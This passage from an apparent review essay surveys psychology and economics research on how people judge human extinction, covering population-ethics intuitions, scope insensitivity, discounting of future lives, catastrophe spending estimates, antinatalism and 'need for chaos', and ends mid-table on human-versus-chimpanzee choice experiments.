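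The researchers suggest that this judgment may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction. Joining these groups could also lead people to the judgment, because members are likely to come across Parfit's argument and learn his answer. Either way, the result shows that the task can distinguish people who accept the argument from those who don't, and that the low figures among the public are not simply due to a confusing question.

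### Whether adding happy people makes the world better

Some people may have thought about the future and still not consider it a loss if later generations never exist. Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson wrote that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If the public agrees, most people's answers to the extinction question follow from their values, and reminding them about the future should not change those answers.

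Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, reported nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Two of the experiments tested this directly. In the first of these, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how adding one person would change the world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, about equally far from the midpoint.

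The researchers then asked 369 other Americans about adding a person either to an empty world or to one with ten billion people who were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants judged that adding a happy person improved the empty world more (5.64) than the populated one (4.74). Fewer than 2% of participants said that the question made no sense or that they did not know how to answer.

*The Asymmetry of population ethics* by Spears (2020) reached a similar conclusion by asking about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly three quarters of participants thought the child's future suffering and happiness were both relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone mattered. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. One possible confounding factor is that a happy child is also likely to make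 its parents happy. Caviola and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because their imaginary worlds contain no parents, and the empty world contains nobody else who could benefit.

Extinction would leave a world without people, and these participants thought such a world would be better with a happy person in it. This supports the idea that the public neglects the future when judging extinction, because people who were neutral about new lives would have no reason to respond to a reminder of the future. But the participants valued the new person only mildly. For a long future to outweigh 6.4 billion deaths, people would also have to multiply that value by the number of future lives.

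### Numbers, averages and suffering

Other experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest that people do not multiply in this way. Participants compared pairs of civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Everyone in them was equally happy, and there was no overpopulation or shortage of resources. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (5.12, where 4 meant no preference). They only slightly preferred ten million to one million (4.33), and they preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. Some participants may still have been thinking of crowding, since several mentioned it in their comments despite the instructions.

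If people felt the same about future generations, this would weaken the case for finding extinction uniquely bad. But the experiment varied how many people live at the same time, not how many generations follow one another. Someone might want a civilisation of 1.5 million people to last as long as possible, and would then have good reason to think the last step, from a few survivors to none, is worse. When participants were asked for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone was unhappy, their median answer was 100. If they had cared only about suffering, they would have answered zero. The researchers suggest that people may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

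People also care a great deal about average happiness. Participants preferred a civilisation of 1,000 people with a happiness level of +100, on a scale from −100 to +100, to one of a billion people at +50, although the larger one contains 500,000 times as much total happiness. Someone who judges humanity by its average would see little added value in a long future that is no better than the present, but much more in a far better one. This might partly explain why the utopia text worked so much better than the reminder.

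Judging by averages can also lead to strange results. Participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first group, because the extra people raised the average. They rejected the same idea when the researchers stated it as a general principle. When Caviola and colleagues randomly told some participants to follow their gut and others to think carefully, the second group gave more weight to total happiness. This is stronger evidence about the effect of reflection than a correlation with puzzle scores, but it concerns imaginary civilisations, and nobody seems to have tried the same instructions with the extinction question.

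Participants in three further experiments said what percentage of a world's people would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. The average answer was about 76% when happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture. When both were mild and exactly equal in intensity, the average was still 62%, though the most common answer was 51%. By the 76% standard, a future in which a third of people suffered terribly would not be worth having, and losing it would not make extinction worse. The utopia text removes that worry by describing a future with much less suffering.

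The threshold depends on the question. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted a larger share of happy people when deciding whether to push a button that would create the world. The average answer was about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group that wants more attention paid to suffering. People may demand less when deciding whether to preserve the world they live in than when deciding whether to create a new one.

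Two reviewers for The Unjournal questioned how much these experiments reveal. According to David Reinstein's summary of their reports, Stijn Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject the view that adding new lives is neutral, because their answers may depend on which populations they can choose from. Bruers also points out that the researchers asked how many happy people would make a world positive overall, but not how many unhappy people would make it negative. People who give happy and unhappy lives equal weight might want a clear majority of one or the other before calling a world positive or negative.

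The other reviewer, who is anonymous, objects that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's view. The data partly support this. Participants were asked whether a very happy civilisation should include another 1,000 people who were happy, but much less so, or whether a very unhappy one should include another 1,000 who were unhappy, but much less so. 40% gave the most extreme answer in favour of average happiness, and 7% gave the most extreme answer in favour of total happiness. It would help to ask the same people both the population questions and the extinction question. Schubert and colleagues did something like this in their first questionnaire, where valuing new happy people was only weakly correlated with finding extinction bad.

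### How humanity ends

Schubert and colleagues replicated their own findings, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. The closest recent work is by Coleman and colleagues, who asked about painful and painless extinction but did not compare either with a catastrophe that left survivors. They suggest that future research make such comparisons, and that it also compare specific causes of extinction with extinction in general.

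Extinctions can differ in more than how painful they are. The philosophical essay *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) also considers whether people consented, whether anyone intended the outcome, whether those who decided had the right to, and whether the outcome could be reversed. In one case, a small elite kills everyone instantly and painlessly with a gas. In another, the last few people on Earth agree that humanity should end and volunteer for sterilisation. Neither case involves much suffering, but many people would probably judge them very differently.

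The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that extinction is a poor test of whether people value future happy lives, because it usually also involves violence, happens without consent and thwarts what living people want. It proposes imagining a world where everyone freely decides not to have children. The scenarios in the sterilisation experiment involved no killing, but they still involved compulsion. Researchers could test whether that matters by describing scenarios in which 80% or 100% of people choose to remain childless. If most participants still judged the step from 80% to 100% worse than the step up to 80%, they would have to be objecting to something other than killing or coercion, such as the loss of future generations or the loneliness of the last generation.

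None of the outcomes in the 2019 experiments included a successor to humanity. Participants in the utopia group read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and some might have answered differently if intelligent machines had survived to preserve both.

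## Studies of how number, time and cost change what people will give

Comparing extinction with a lesser catastrophe means weighing one huge number of deaths against another and deciding how much lives in later centuries matter. Psychologists and economists have long studied how people make both kinds of judgment, but usually about smaller harms, such as birds dying in oil, refugees with cholera or deaths from pollution. The same habits might affect judgments about extinction, but this is mostly an inference, because few of the experiments mentioned extinction.

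### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska led to the best-known experiment on how numbers affect what people will give. Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. One way to price such harm is a contingent valuation survey, which asks people how much they would pay to prevent it. Exxon hired a group of economists to test the method.

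Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl land and die. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Nothing else differed between the groups. They said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group.

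The average answer comes to 4 cents a bird for 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent for 200,000. Scope insensitivity means valuing something almost the same when the number affected grows many times over. The answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so chance could have hidden a true difference of up to about $37 between the averages for the smallest and largest numbers. Even then, saving a hundred times as many birds would have raised payments by less than half.

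Exxon stood to gain if the method failed, but Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the company didn't influence the choice of topics or how the team ran the studies. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass and was surprised when it didn't. An expert panel convened by a US government agency later said that such surveys should have to show that people's answers change with the size of the harm.

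Economists still disagree about how general the result is. Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, counts more than 30 tests that gave different numbers to separate groups, and rejects the critics' claim that hardly any exist beyond those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Defenders of the method accept that scope insensitivity sometimes occurs, but think careful design and testing can usually prevent it. Boyle points out that shoppers normally compare a product with its alternatives, whereas these participants saw a single number. Someone who has never thought about waterfowl can't easily tell whether 20,000 deaths is a lot.

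Unlike participants in the bird study, Schubert's participants could compare three outcomes side by side: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying and 100% dying. The bird study may therefore be more relevant to surveys that ask about extinction on its own.

### Lives as a share of the people in danger

People also respond to proportions when only the total should matter. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) told 162 students about planes that could purify water for Rwandan refugees with a deadly disease. A plane could keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went. The students rated the benefit of sending one at 6.46 out of 8 for a camp of 11,000 people, but 4.54 for a camp of 250,000. They chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane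 would save more people in a small camp.

The students marked down the large camps just as much when those camps already had 93% of the water they needed as when they had 5%. This suggests that they weren't acting on the sensible reasons to prefer a small camp, such as the risk that a little clean water might start a riot among 250,000 desperate people, or that those who recovered might soon catch the disease again. If they had been, the plane should have seemed least useful in a large camp with hardly any clean water.

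In a smaller study of 54 students, 44% said it was better to save 4,500 people in a small camp than 4,500 in a large one, even though nearly all the students had just confirmed that the numbers were the same.

In a third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. Of these students, 65% set a higher number for diseases that killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. The students then saw all three treatments listed together, with the number of people each would save. Most ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the share of the disease's victims saved.

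The same students could therefore appear sensitive or insensitive to numbers, depending on the question. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the question drew attention to the lives saved and made the options easy to compare.

### Why the numbers have so little effect

One explanation is that people judge by feeling, and their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* argues that information without feeling means little to us and has little effect on our decisions. Slovic writes in *If I Look At The Mass* that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many.

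In one experiment that Slovic describes, people who had just earned some money in another study could give up to $5 of it to a children's charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old African girl, gave more than twice as much as those who read about millions of hungry Africans. Those who read about both gave less than those who read only about Rokia. Because Rokia had a name and a story, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference arose because she was one person and how much because donors felt they knew her.

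Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare numbers of deaths with brightness or loudness, where each equal increase feels smaller than the last. They cite a study by Summers and colleagues in which the perceived size of a war grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large.

We can use the same curve to illustrate Parfit's comparison. Suppose the deaths of all eight billion people feel like 100 units of badness. The deaths of 80% would then feel like 93, because 0.8<sup>0.32</sup> is about 0.93. Going from no catastrophe to 80% dead would seem about 13 times as bad as going from 80% dead to extinction, although it adds only four times as many deaths.

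But if people think about the survivors instead, and a full population is worth 100 units, the same curve makes the 20% who survive worth 60. Losing the first 80% of humanity would then remove 40 units of value and losing the last 20% would remove 60, so extinction would be uniquely bad. Scope insensitivity alone therefore can't explain why most participants found the loss of the first 80% worse. It would also matter whether they were thinking about the dead or the living, and the task described the outcomes by how many people die.

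Kahneman and colleagues proposed instead that people picture a typical case and answer according to how much it upsets them. Someone asked about the ponds may imagine one exhausted bird covered in oil, and the picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying. Similarly, someone asked about extinction may imagine a nuclear war and react to that, without thinking about the centuries that would have followed. This explains the bird results well but the refugee results less well, since a sick refugee looks much the same in either camp. In the refugee study, the students seem to have judged what share of the problem the plane would solve.

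Kahneman and colleagues concluded that such surveys measure attitudes rather than economic values. On this view, people who write down $80 are using dollars to express how strongly they feel about dying birds, much as they might use a scale from 1 to 7, so we could not calculate what the birds are worth by multiplying the $80 by the number of households in the country. The extinction surveys mostly used rating scales, which have the same limit. An average badness rating of 5.56 out of 7 shows that people think extinction is bad, but not how many ordinary disasters they would consider equally bad.

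### Asking about one before asking about many

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Unit Asking*, found a simple way to make donors consider how many people need help. They first asked people how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, explains that if some people hear about one needy child and others about 20, the two groups offer almost the same amount, but people who have just named a sum for one child tend to offer more for 20.

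The method greatly increased donations in both real and imaginary fundraisers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, the largest effect came from 101 wealthy business students whom the researchers asked to support the work of 70 doctoral students. Those who first considered a single doctoral student gave over 500% more than the control group. A few generous people can raise the average a lot in a group that small, but the researchers also suspect that rich people can afford to give more.

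Later experiments suggest that unit asking produces a one-time increase in donations but doesn't make them keep growing as the group gets larger. If so, it makes people more generous without making them more sensitive to scope. Epperson, Diederich and Goeschl (2025), in *How to Design the Ask*, tested a similar method with 8,673 people, who chose how many units of a charitable good to fund instead of simply giving money. Well-designed versions of the scheme raised donations substantially.

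Coleman applied the idea behind unit asking to extinction by asking about a city of one million people. The city and the world are less comparable than one child and 20 children, because a person who thinks in proportions will see a 100% loss in both the city and the world.

### How many future lives equal one life now

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households. In one version of the question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford a programme to save one group or the other, but not both. The researchers varied the numbers and dates between households to estimate how many future lives the typical person would trade for one life today.

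| When the programme saves lives | Future lives equal to one life now | Implied discount per year |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 2.3 | 17% |
| In 25 years | 6 | 7% |
| In 100 years | about 45 | 4% |

A delay of five years makes a large difference to people, but each additional year matters less, so the discount per year falls as the date moves further away. People also differed a great deal. 47% chose to save 100 people now rather than 7,000 in a century, while about 10% preferred the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

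This kind of discounting could greatly affect how bad extinction seems. In the earlier example, the survivors of a catastrophe recover after 200 years and then have 130 million births a year. Suppose each century of delay divides the value of a life by 45. A life at the time of the recovery would then count for 1/2,025 of a life today. All the births after that, however long humanity lasted, would add up to only about 1.7 million present lives, far fewer than the 1.6 billion deaths in the step from 80% of people dying to extinction. People who discounted the future this way would therefore have no reason to call extinction uniquely bad.

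The discounting in the example is probably too steep, since the yearly discount rate in Cropper's data falls over time. Cropper and colleagues asked about saving people who would be alive in the future, not about making sure that future people exist.

In the survey around Washington, D.C., 32% of those who always chose the present said that one should live day by day, 31% said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. People who count on technology may value future lives as much as present ones but expect future people to need less help. That reason doesn't apply to human extinction, because technology can't save people who will never exist.

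Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, asked 401 people several kinds of question and found that their answers depended heavily on the format. In many formats, people showed no preference for present generations over future ones. A choice between two programmes raises doubts about whether the later one will work or still be needed. Asking directly whether one death is worse than another leaves less room for those doubts. Cropper's ratio of 45 to 1 should therefore not be taken as the value people place on future lives.

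*Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports a representative British survey of nearly 10,000 people. Respondents compared policies that would benefit different generations, both health policies that save lives and environmental policies that protect against floods. Only a minority chose the policy that most favoured their own generation, which suggests that most people do not simply put themselves first when judging public policy.

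### Distance and the people who look past it

Psychological distance is the sense that something is remote because it is far off in time or space, affects strangers, or may never happen. Future generations are distant in several of these ways at once. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 5,095 Americans to find out how much each kind of distance matters. People valued lives less the more generations away those lives were, and uncertainty about the future also contributed.

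Better evidence that what we do now will help people in the distant future should change the minds of those who discount distant lives because they doubt it. But such evidence may do little to persuade those who care less about strangers in the year 2500 because they feel no connection with them.

Some people say they care about distant generations almost as much as their own. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports that, across two samples, 18% to 34% of people leaned towards treating people in the future as equally important, while 47% to 61% leaned towards helping people now, depending on the sample and question. Older people tended to favour the present more. Cropper and colleagues also found higher discount rates among older people, perhaps because they were less likely to benefit from a programme 25 years away.

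People who put future generations first are often called longtermists. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) argue that far more people agree with the principles of longtermism than the size of the movement suggests. They also point out that there has been little evidence for critics' worry that longtermists neglect people who are alive now. They raise the possibility that longtermists value present people at least as much as everyone else does, which would make concern for the future part of a wider concern for others.

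Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed separate measures of concern for future generations and of impartial concern, which means counting people equally no matter when they live. A grandparent might care deeply about the next two generations but less about people a thousand years from now. They compared scores on both measures with people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the long-term future, and with related beliefs such as utilitarianism. In a review of moral regard for future generations, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) cite evidence that people who include the distant future in their moral circle are also more generous towards it. These are correlations, so the explanation may simply be that generous people say they care about everyone.

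Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) ask whether people who are aware of threats to humanity will do anything about them. They note that people agree the early extinction of humanity would be bad, yet consistently put present generations before future ones. Coleman's participants showed a similar gap between calling extinction bad and prioritizing its prevention.

### What people would pay

Survey answers about how much extra tax people would pay to lower the risk of extinction from asteroids, pandemics or AI would be hard to interpret, partly because they would depend on how the question was asked. Exxon's economists ran a second experiment, with 1,607 people, about a programme to reduce the damage from oil spills. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those asked to name the most they would pay named $1,000 or more. People also tend to promise more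 than they pay. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments were typically 35% higher than real ones.

The median participant in Coleman's study wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, but this doesn't show how much of their own money they would give.

Governments usually value safety by what people pay to protect themselves. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. American agencies infer it mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and in 2021 the US Department of Transportation used figures between about $7 million and $16.5 million.

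Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply this method to disasters that kill at least five billion people. Since the world population is under nine billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a disaster. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over the next decade. They propose measures including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, which they estimate would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

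| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | about 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.00055 × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |

The package would cost about $1,210 per American and provide a benefit of about $1,960. Roughly 80% of that benefit would go to Americans already alive, so it would be worth the cost even without counting the benefits to later generations.

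The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would cost more than it was worth on these figures. But they think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and they chose cautious values for the rest of the calculation. With less cautious values, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

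The case for the pandemic measures depends less on guesswork. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

This method avoids scope insensitivity because it doesn't ask anyone to put a value on billions of lives. It starts from what people pay for their own safety and scales that up to the number of lives at stake. However, it leaves out the loss that Parfit thought mattered most. Extinction is not uniquely bad under this method, because the value rises in proportion to the number of deaths prevented. Preventing the deaths of all nine billion people would be worth 1.8 times as much as preventing the deaths of five billion.

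Shulman and Thornley would account for the distant future using what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. Governments could spend this money on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. The $5 is only an illustration, and finding the real figure would raise the same problem as with the birds, since people might offer the same amount whether they thought the refuges would protect a thousand years of human history or a million.

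## People who say human extinction would be good

In the three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 6.5% and 9.1% of participants said human extinction would be good. Most studies of extinction measure how much people care about preventing it, and nobody seems to have studied this minority directly. What we know about their reasons comes from research on related attitudes, such as the belief that it is wrong to have children and the wish to see society destroyed.

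### How many people say it

Across the three surveys, only 42 people answered "good".

| Sample | Answered "good" | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 12 of 185 | 6.5% | 4% to 11% |
| United States, 2024 | 17 of 251 | 6.8% | 4% to 11% |
| China, 2023 | 13 of 143 | 9.1% | 5% to 15% |

The last column gives the range of true figures consistent with each result if the participants were a random sample. The participants were volunteers from online panels, so the real uncertainty is larger. The ranges overlap so much that the Chinese figure is no evidence of a difference between the countries. Together, the two American samples give 29 people out of 436, or 6.7%, with a range of about 5% to 9%.

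When an answer is this rare, a few careless participants can noticeably change the percentage who give it. Someone who picks at random from "good", "neither" and "bad" will say "good" a third of the time. Suppose the 13 people who failed the attention check in the first American survey and the 59 who failed it in China were all answering at random, and the check had five possible answers. One in five random answerers would have passed by luck, leaving about three in the American sample and 15 in the Chinese one. They would have given about one of the 12 American "good" answers and five of the 13 Chinese ones. Without these participants, about 6% of the sample in each country would have answered "good". The real check may have worked differently, but carelessness could explain the whole gap between the countries, though little of the American figure.

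An attention check doesn't catch people who read the question and answer "good" as a joke. At the end of a survey of German speakers, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026, *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*) asked participants whether they had taken part seriously and told them that the answer would not affect their pay. Only three of about 850 said they had not, though people who give joke answers may not admit it. Coleman's second American survey allows a better test, because the same people also rated how bad extinction would be. Anyone who answered "good" and then "extremely bad" was probably not paying attention. The researchers have published their data, so these people would be easy to count.

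No larger poll seems to have asked whether extinction would be good. If the American figure is right, researchers would have to survey about 3,000 people to find 200 who think so.

### Expecting extinction, or not minding it

Larger polls have asked whether people expect extinction, which doesn't show whether they want it. YouGov (2022) found that 9% of 1,747 British adults thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime, including 13% of those aged 18 to 24 and 4% of those over 65. Few respondents seemed resigned to disaster, since 84% wanted the government to have a realistic plan for a pandemic, 81% for climate change and 79% for nuclear war.

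In a 2019 poll of 1,000 American voters reported by The Washington Times (2019), 29% thought it at least somewhat likely that the Earth would become uninhabitable and humanity would be wiped out within 10 to 15 years. Among voters under 35, 51% thought so. Many of the young people in an international survey about climate change by Hickman and colleagues (2021) agreed that humanity is doomed. People who say this may be making a prediction or expressing fear, which doesn't mean they want it to happen.

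Some people look forward to the end of the world without necessarily wanting humanity to end. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans in a study led by Matthew Billet believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers also asked whether the end would be good or bad. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see it more positively than others did, as a necessary step towards something better. A believer who expects God to renew the world could welcome its end and still be horrified by human extinction. People who saw the end as good were also more willing to support extreme measures against threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers found this puzzling, but it suggests that these people did not simply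 want everyone to die.

Indifference is much more common than approval. For every person in Coleman's American samples who said extinction would be good, about four said it would be neither good nor bad. Schubert's earlier survey offered only "bad" and "not bad", and 22% chose "not bad". If that group divided in the same proportions as Coleman's samples, about a fifth of it, or 4% to 5% of all participants, thought extinction would be good.

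### The argument that it is wrong to have children

Some people may call extinction good because they have thought about it carefully. The best-known philosophical case comes from David Benatar, a defender of antinatalism, the view that having children is morally wrong. Benatar's case has two parts, as Schönegger (2021) explains in *What’s up with anti-natalists?*

Part of Benatar's argument is an asymmetry between harm and benefit. When a person exists, the harms in their life are bad and the benefits are good. If the person never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of harm is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of benefits is not bad, because nobody is deprived of them. In his view, never existing therefore avoids something bad and has no disadvantage.

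By itself, this would imply that a life that is blissful except for a single pinprick would be better not started, but a pinprick is a very weak reason to stop having children. Benatar therefore also argues that even the best lives are very bad, and much worse than the people living them think. If both parts are right, creating a person seriously harms them. Humanity would die out within about a century if everyone acted on this conclusion.

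A critic can ask why the absence of pain should matter when nobody exists to enjoy it, if the absence of happiness doesn't. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. This suggests that few people share Benatar's premise, though it doesn't show that the premise is false. Other antinatalists don't rely on this premise. Some argue that nobody can consent to being born, and others compare having children to overconsumption because both burden the environment.

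Even an antinatalist might have answered "bad" in Coleman's surveys, because most participants pictured a painful catastrophe, which someone who objects to suffering would oppose. The question may therefore miss people who would welcome a peaceful, voluntary end to humanity. Those who answer "good" may also include people with very different motives, such as technologists who would be happy for machines to replace us.

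### Who agrees with antinatalist arguments

Schönegger asked 194 Americans how much they agreed with four antinatalist statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they leaned toward disagreeing with two versions of Benatar's asymmetry argument (2.52 for each). They were almost neutral (2.93) about the claim that having children is wrong because humans do so much harm to each other, animals and the environment. They agreed slightly (3.20) that parents who expect their children to have miserable lives should not have them, a view that many people who are not antinatalists could also accept.

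The average answer about human harmfulness was slightly below neutral, but answers varied so much that at least 24% of participants must have agreed with the claim. That is several times the share of Coleman's participants who called extinction good. Perhaps people agree with such a statement to complain about human behaviour, without concluding that humanity should end. The researchers also recruited from different online panels, so the participants may not be comparable.

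Schönegger's main question was whether agreement with antinatalism correlates with "dark" personality traits. It correlated strongly with psychopathy, which here means low empathy and little regard for ordinary morality, and with Machiavellianism, which means cynicism about morality and a readiness to get ahead at other people's expense. The correlation with narcissism, an exaggerated admiration for oneself, was weaker. These traits vary across the general population, and the study did not diagnose anyone with a disorder.

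But some of these correlations may come from careless answers. Schönegger excluded 82 of the original 276 participants because they could not summarise one of the arguments in their own words. A follow-up two months later included 99 people who had passed this test both times. The correlations with antinatalism were lower in the more carefully selected groups.

| Trait | Everyone | Passed the test | Passed it twice |
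|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Narcissism | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

People who agree with whatever they read will score high on both antinatalism and dark traits, which creates a correlation even if the two are unrelated. This could explain why the correlation for narcissism disappeared. The correlations for psychopathy and Machiavellianism remained substantial, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain them. Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2024) later tried to replicate the work with more detailed measures of the dark traits and again found the expected link for some of them.

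Agreement was also higher among participants with more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.54). People who are depressed may feel that their own life is not worth living and conclude the same about other lives. Similarly, Schubert's participants thought extinction less bad if they expected a worse future. But Schönegger's participants did not become more antinatalist when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Average agreement with the statement about how harmful humans are fell from 2.93 to 2.44, although the people hit hardest by the pandemic may have been less likely to take part in the follow-up.

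These findings do not show whether antinatalism is true. Low mood might make people underestimate how good life is, but some psychologists think mildly depressed people see certain things more accurately because they lack the usual optimism. Schönegger leans towards the first interpretation but does not claim that the data settle it. The majority's view may also be biased, since evolution would favour people who feel that having children is good whether or not it is. Schönegger also mentions, but did not test, the possibility that some people oppose having children out of unusually strong concern for those who would suffer. Antinatalists could then include both unusually callous and unusually compassionate people, even if antinatalism correlates positively with psychopathy across the whole sample.

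*Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*, by Schönegger, Maier and Bastos, reports that earlier studies, including Schönegger's own, had used improvised measures that nobody had tested for reliability. The three researchers developed a new questionnaire that may measure antinatalism better. They started from 22 statements drawn from the philosophical literature and ran four studies with 1,088 participants.

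### The wish for destruction

Someone might also call extinction good because they want everything destroyed. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, studied a milder form of this wish in eight surveys with 10,921 Americans. They define "need for chaos" as a desire to destroy the established order and start again. Participants rated statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things." In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of the statements. Even so, Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15% of Americans lean towards chaos.

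The statement closest to extinction describes fantasising about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. National surveys have used it, including a YouGov survey of 1,600 Americans in early 2025, according to Asia Times (2025). Among the 817 German speakers surveyed by Bertrams and Krispenz, the average answer was 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the most common was 1. Given that average and the spread of the answers, at most about 12% can have agreed even slightly.

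Even those who agreed were fantasising about a near-extinction catastrophe, presumably with themselves among the survivors. Petersen and colleagues see the need for chaos as a strategy for gaining status. The need was strongest among people who take risks to gain status and feel that society has pushed them aside, especially those who think they themselves have lost standing. Human extinction would not help them gain status, because nobody would be left to rank below them.

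Others may care less about what comes afterwards. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux and colleagues found evidence in large representative surveys from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States that some people seek chaos to rebuild society, while others enjoy destruction for its own sake. The second group has less reason to object to extinction, but the surveys did not ask about it. Bertrams and Krispenz found signs of both motives in the German answers, but the two were strongly correlated.

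People who hate humanity don't necessarily want chaos. Bertrams and Krispenz also measured misanthropy, which they regard as a result of embittering experiences. Its correlation with the need for chaos was 0.29, so differences in one account for only about 8% of the differences in the other. One of the four statements in the misanthropy measure was "I sometimes feel hatred toward mankind or at least a part of it." Someone who hates one group of people but wants everyone else to live could agree with that.

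## Choice experiments between humans, animals, aliens and digital minds

If people value humans only for their minds, they should care equally about a machine that thought and felt as much as a person does. If they are speciesist, no machine could fully replace humans. We can't tell which is true from everyday choices, because almost every human has a more complex mind than almost every animal. Psychologists therefore ask people to choose between saving a human and saving another being whose mind is described as equal or better, and check whether they still save the human.

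A preference that remains under these conditions suggests speciesism, as long as participants believe what they read and the two beings don't differ in some other way that matters. Most of these experiments use animals or aliens, and very few make people choose between a human and a machine.

### Humans and chimpanzees with equal minds

For the six studies in *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues recruited 2,217 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed checks of attention and understanding.

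In one study, 250 participants read about scientists who had brought together chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans to see how they solved puzzles. Some had "lower" mental capacity, with no self-awareness, no ability to plan and no sense of right and wrong. Others had "higher" capacity, with some language, simple planning, and feelings such as grief and guilt. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of the individuals could suffer equally. They then imagined that two individuals had caught a deadly disease and there was only enough medicine for one.

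| Human's capacity | Chimpanzee's capacity | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
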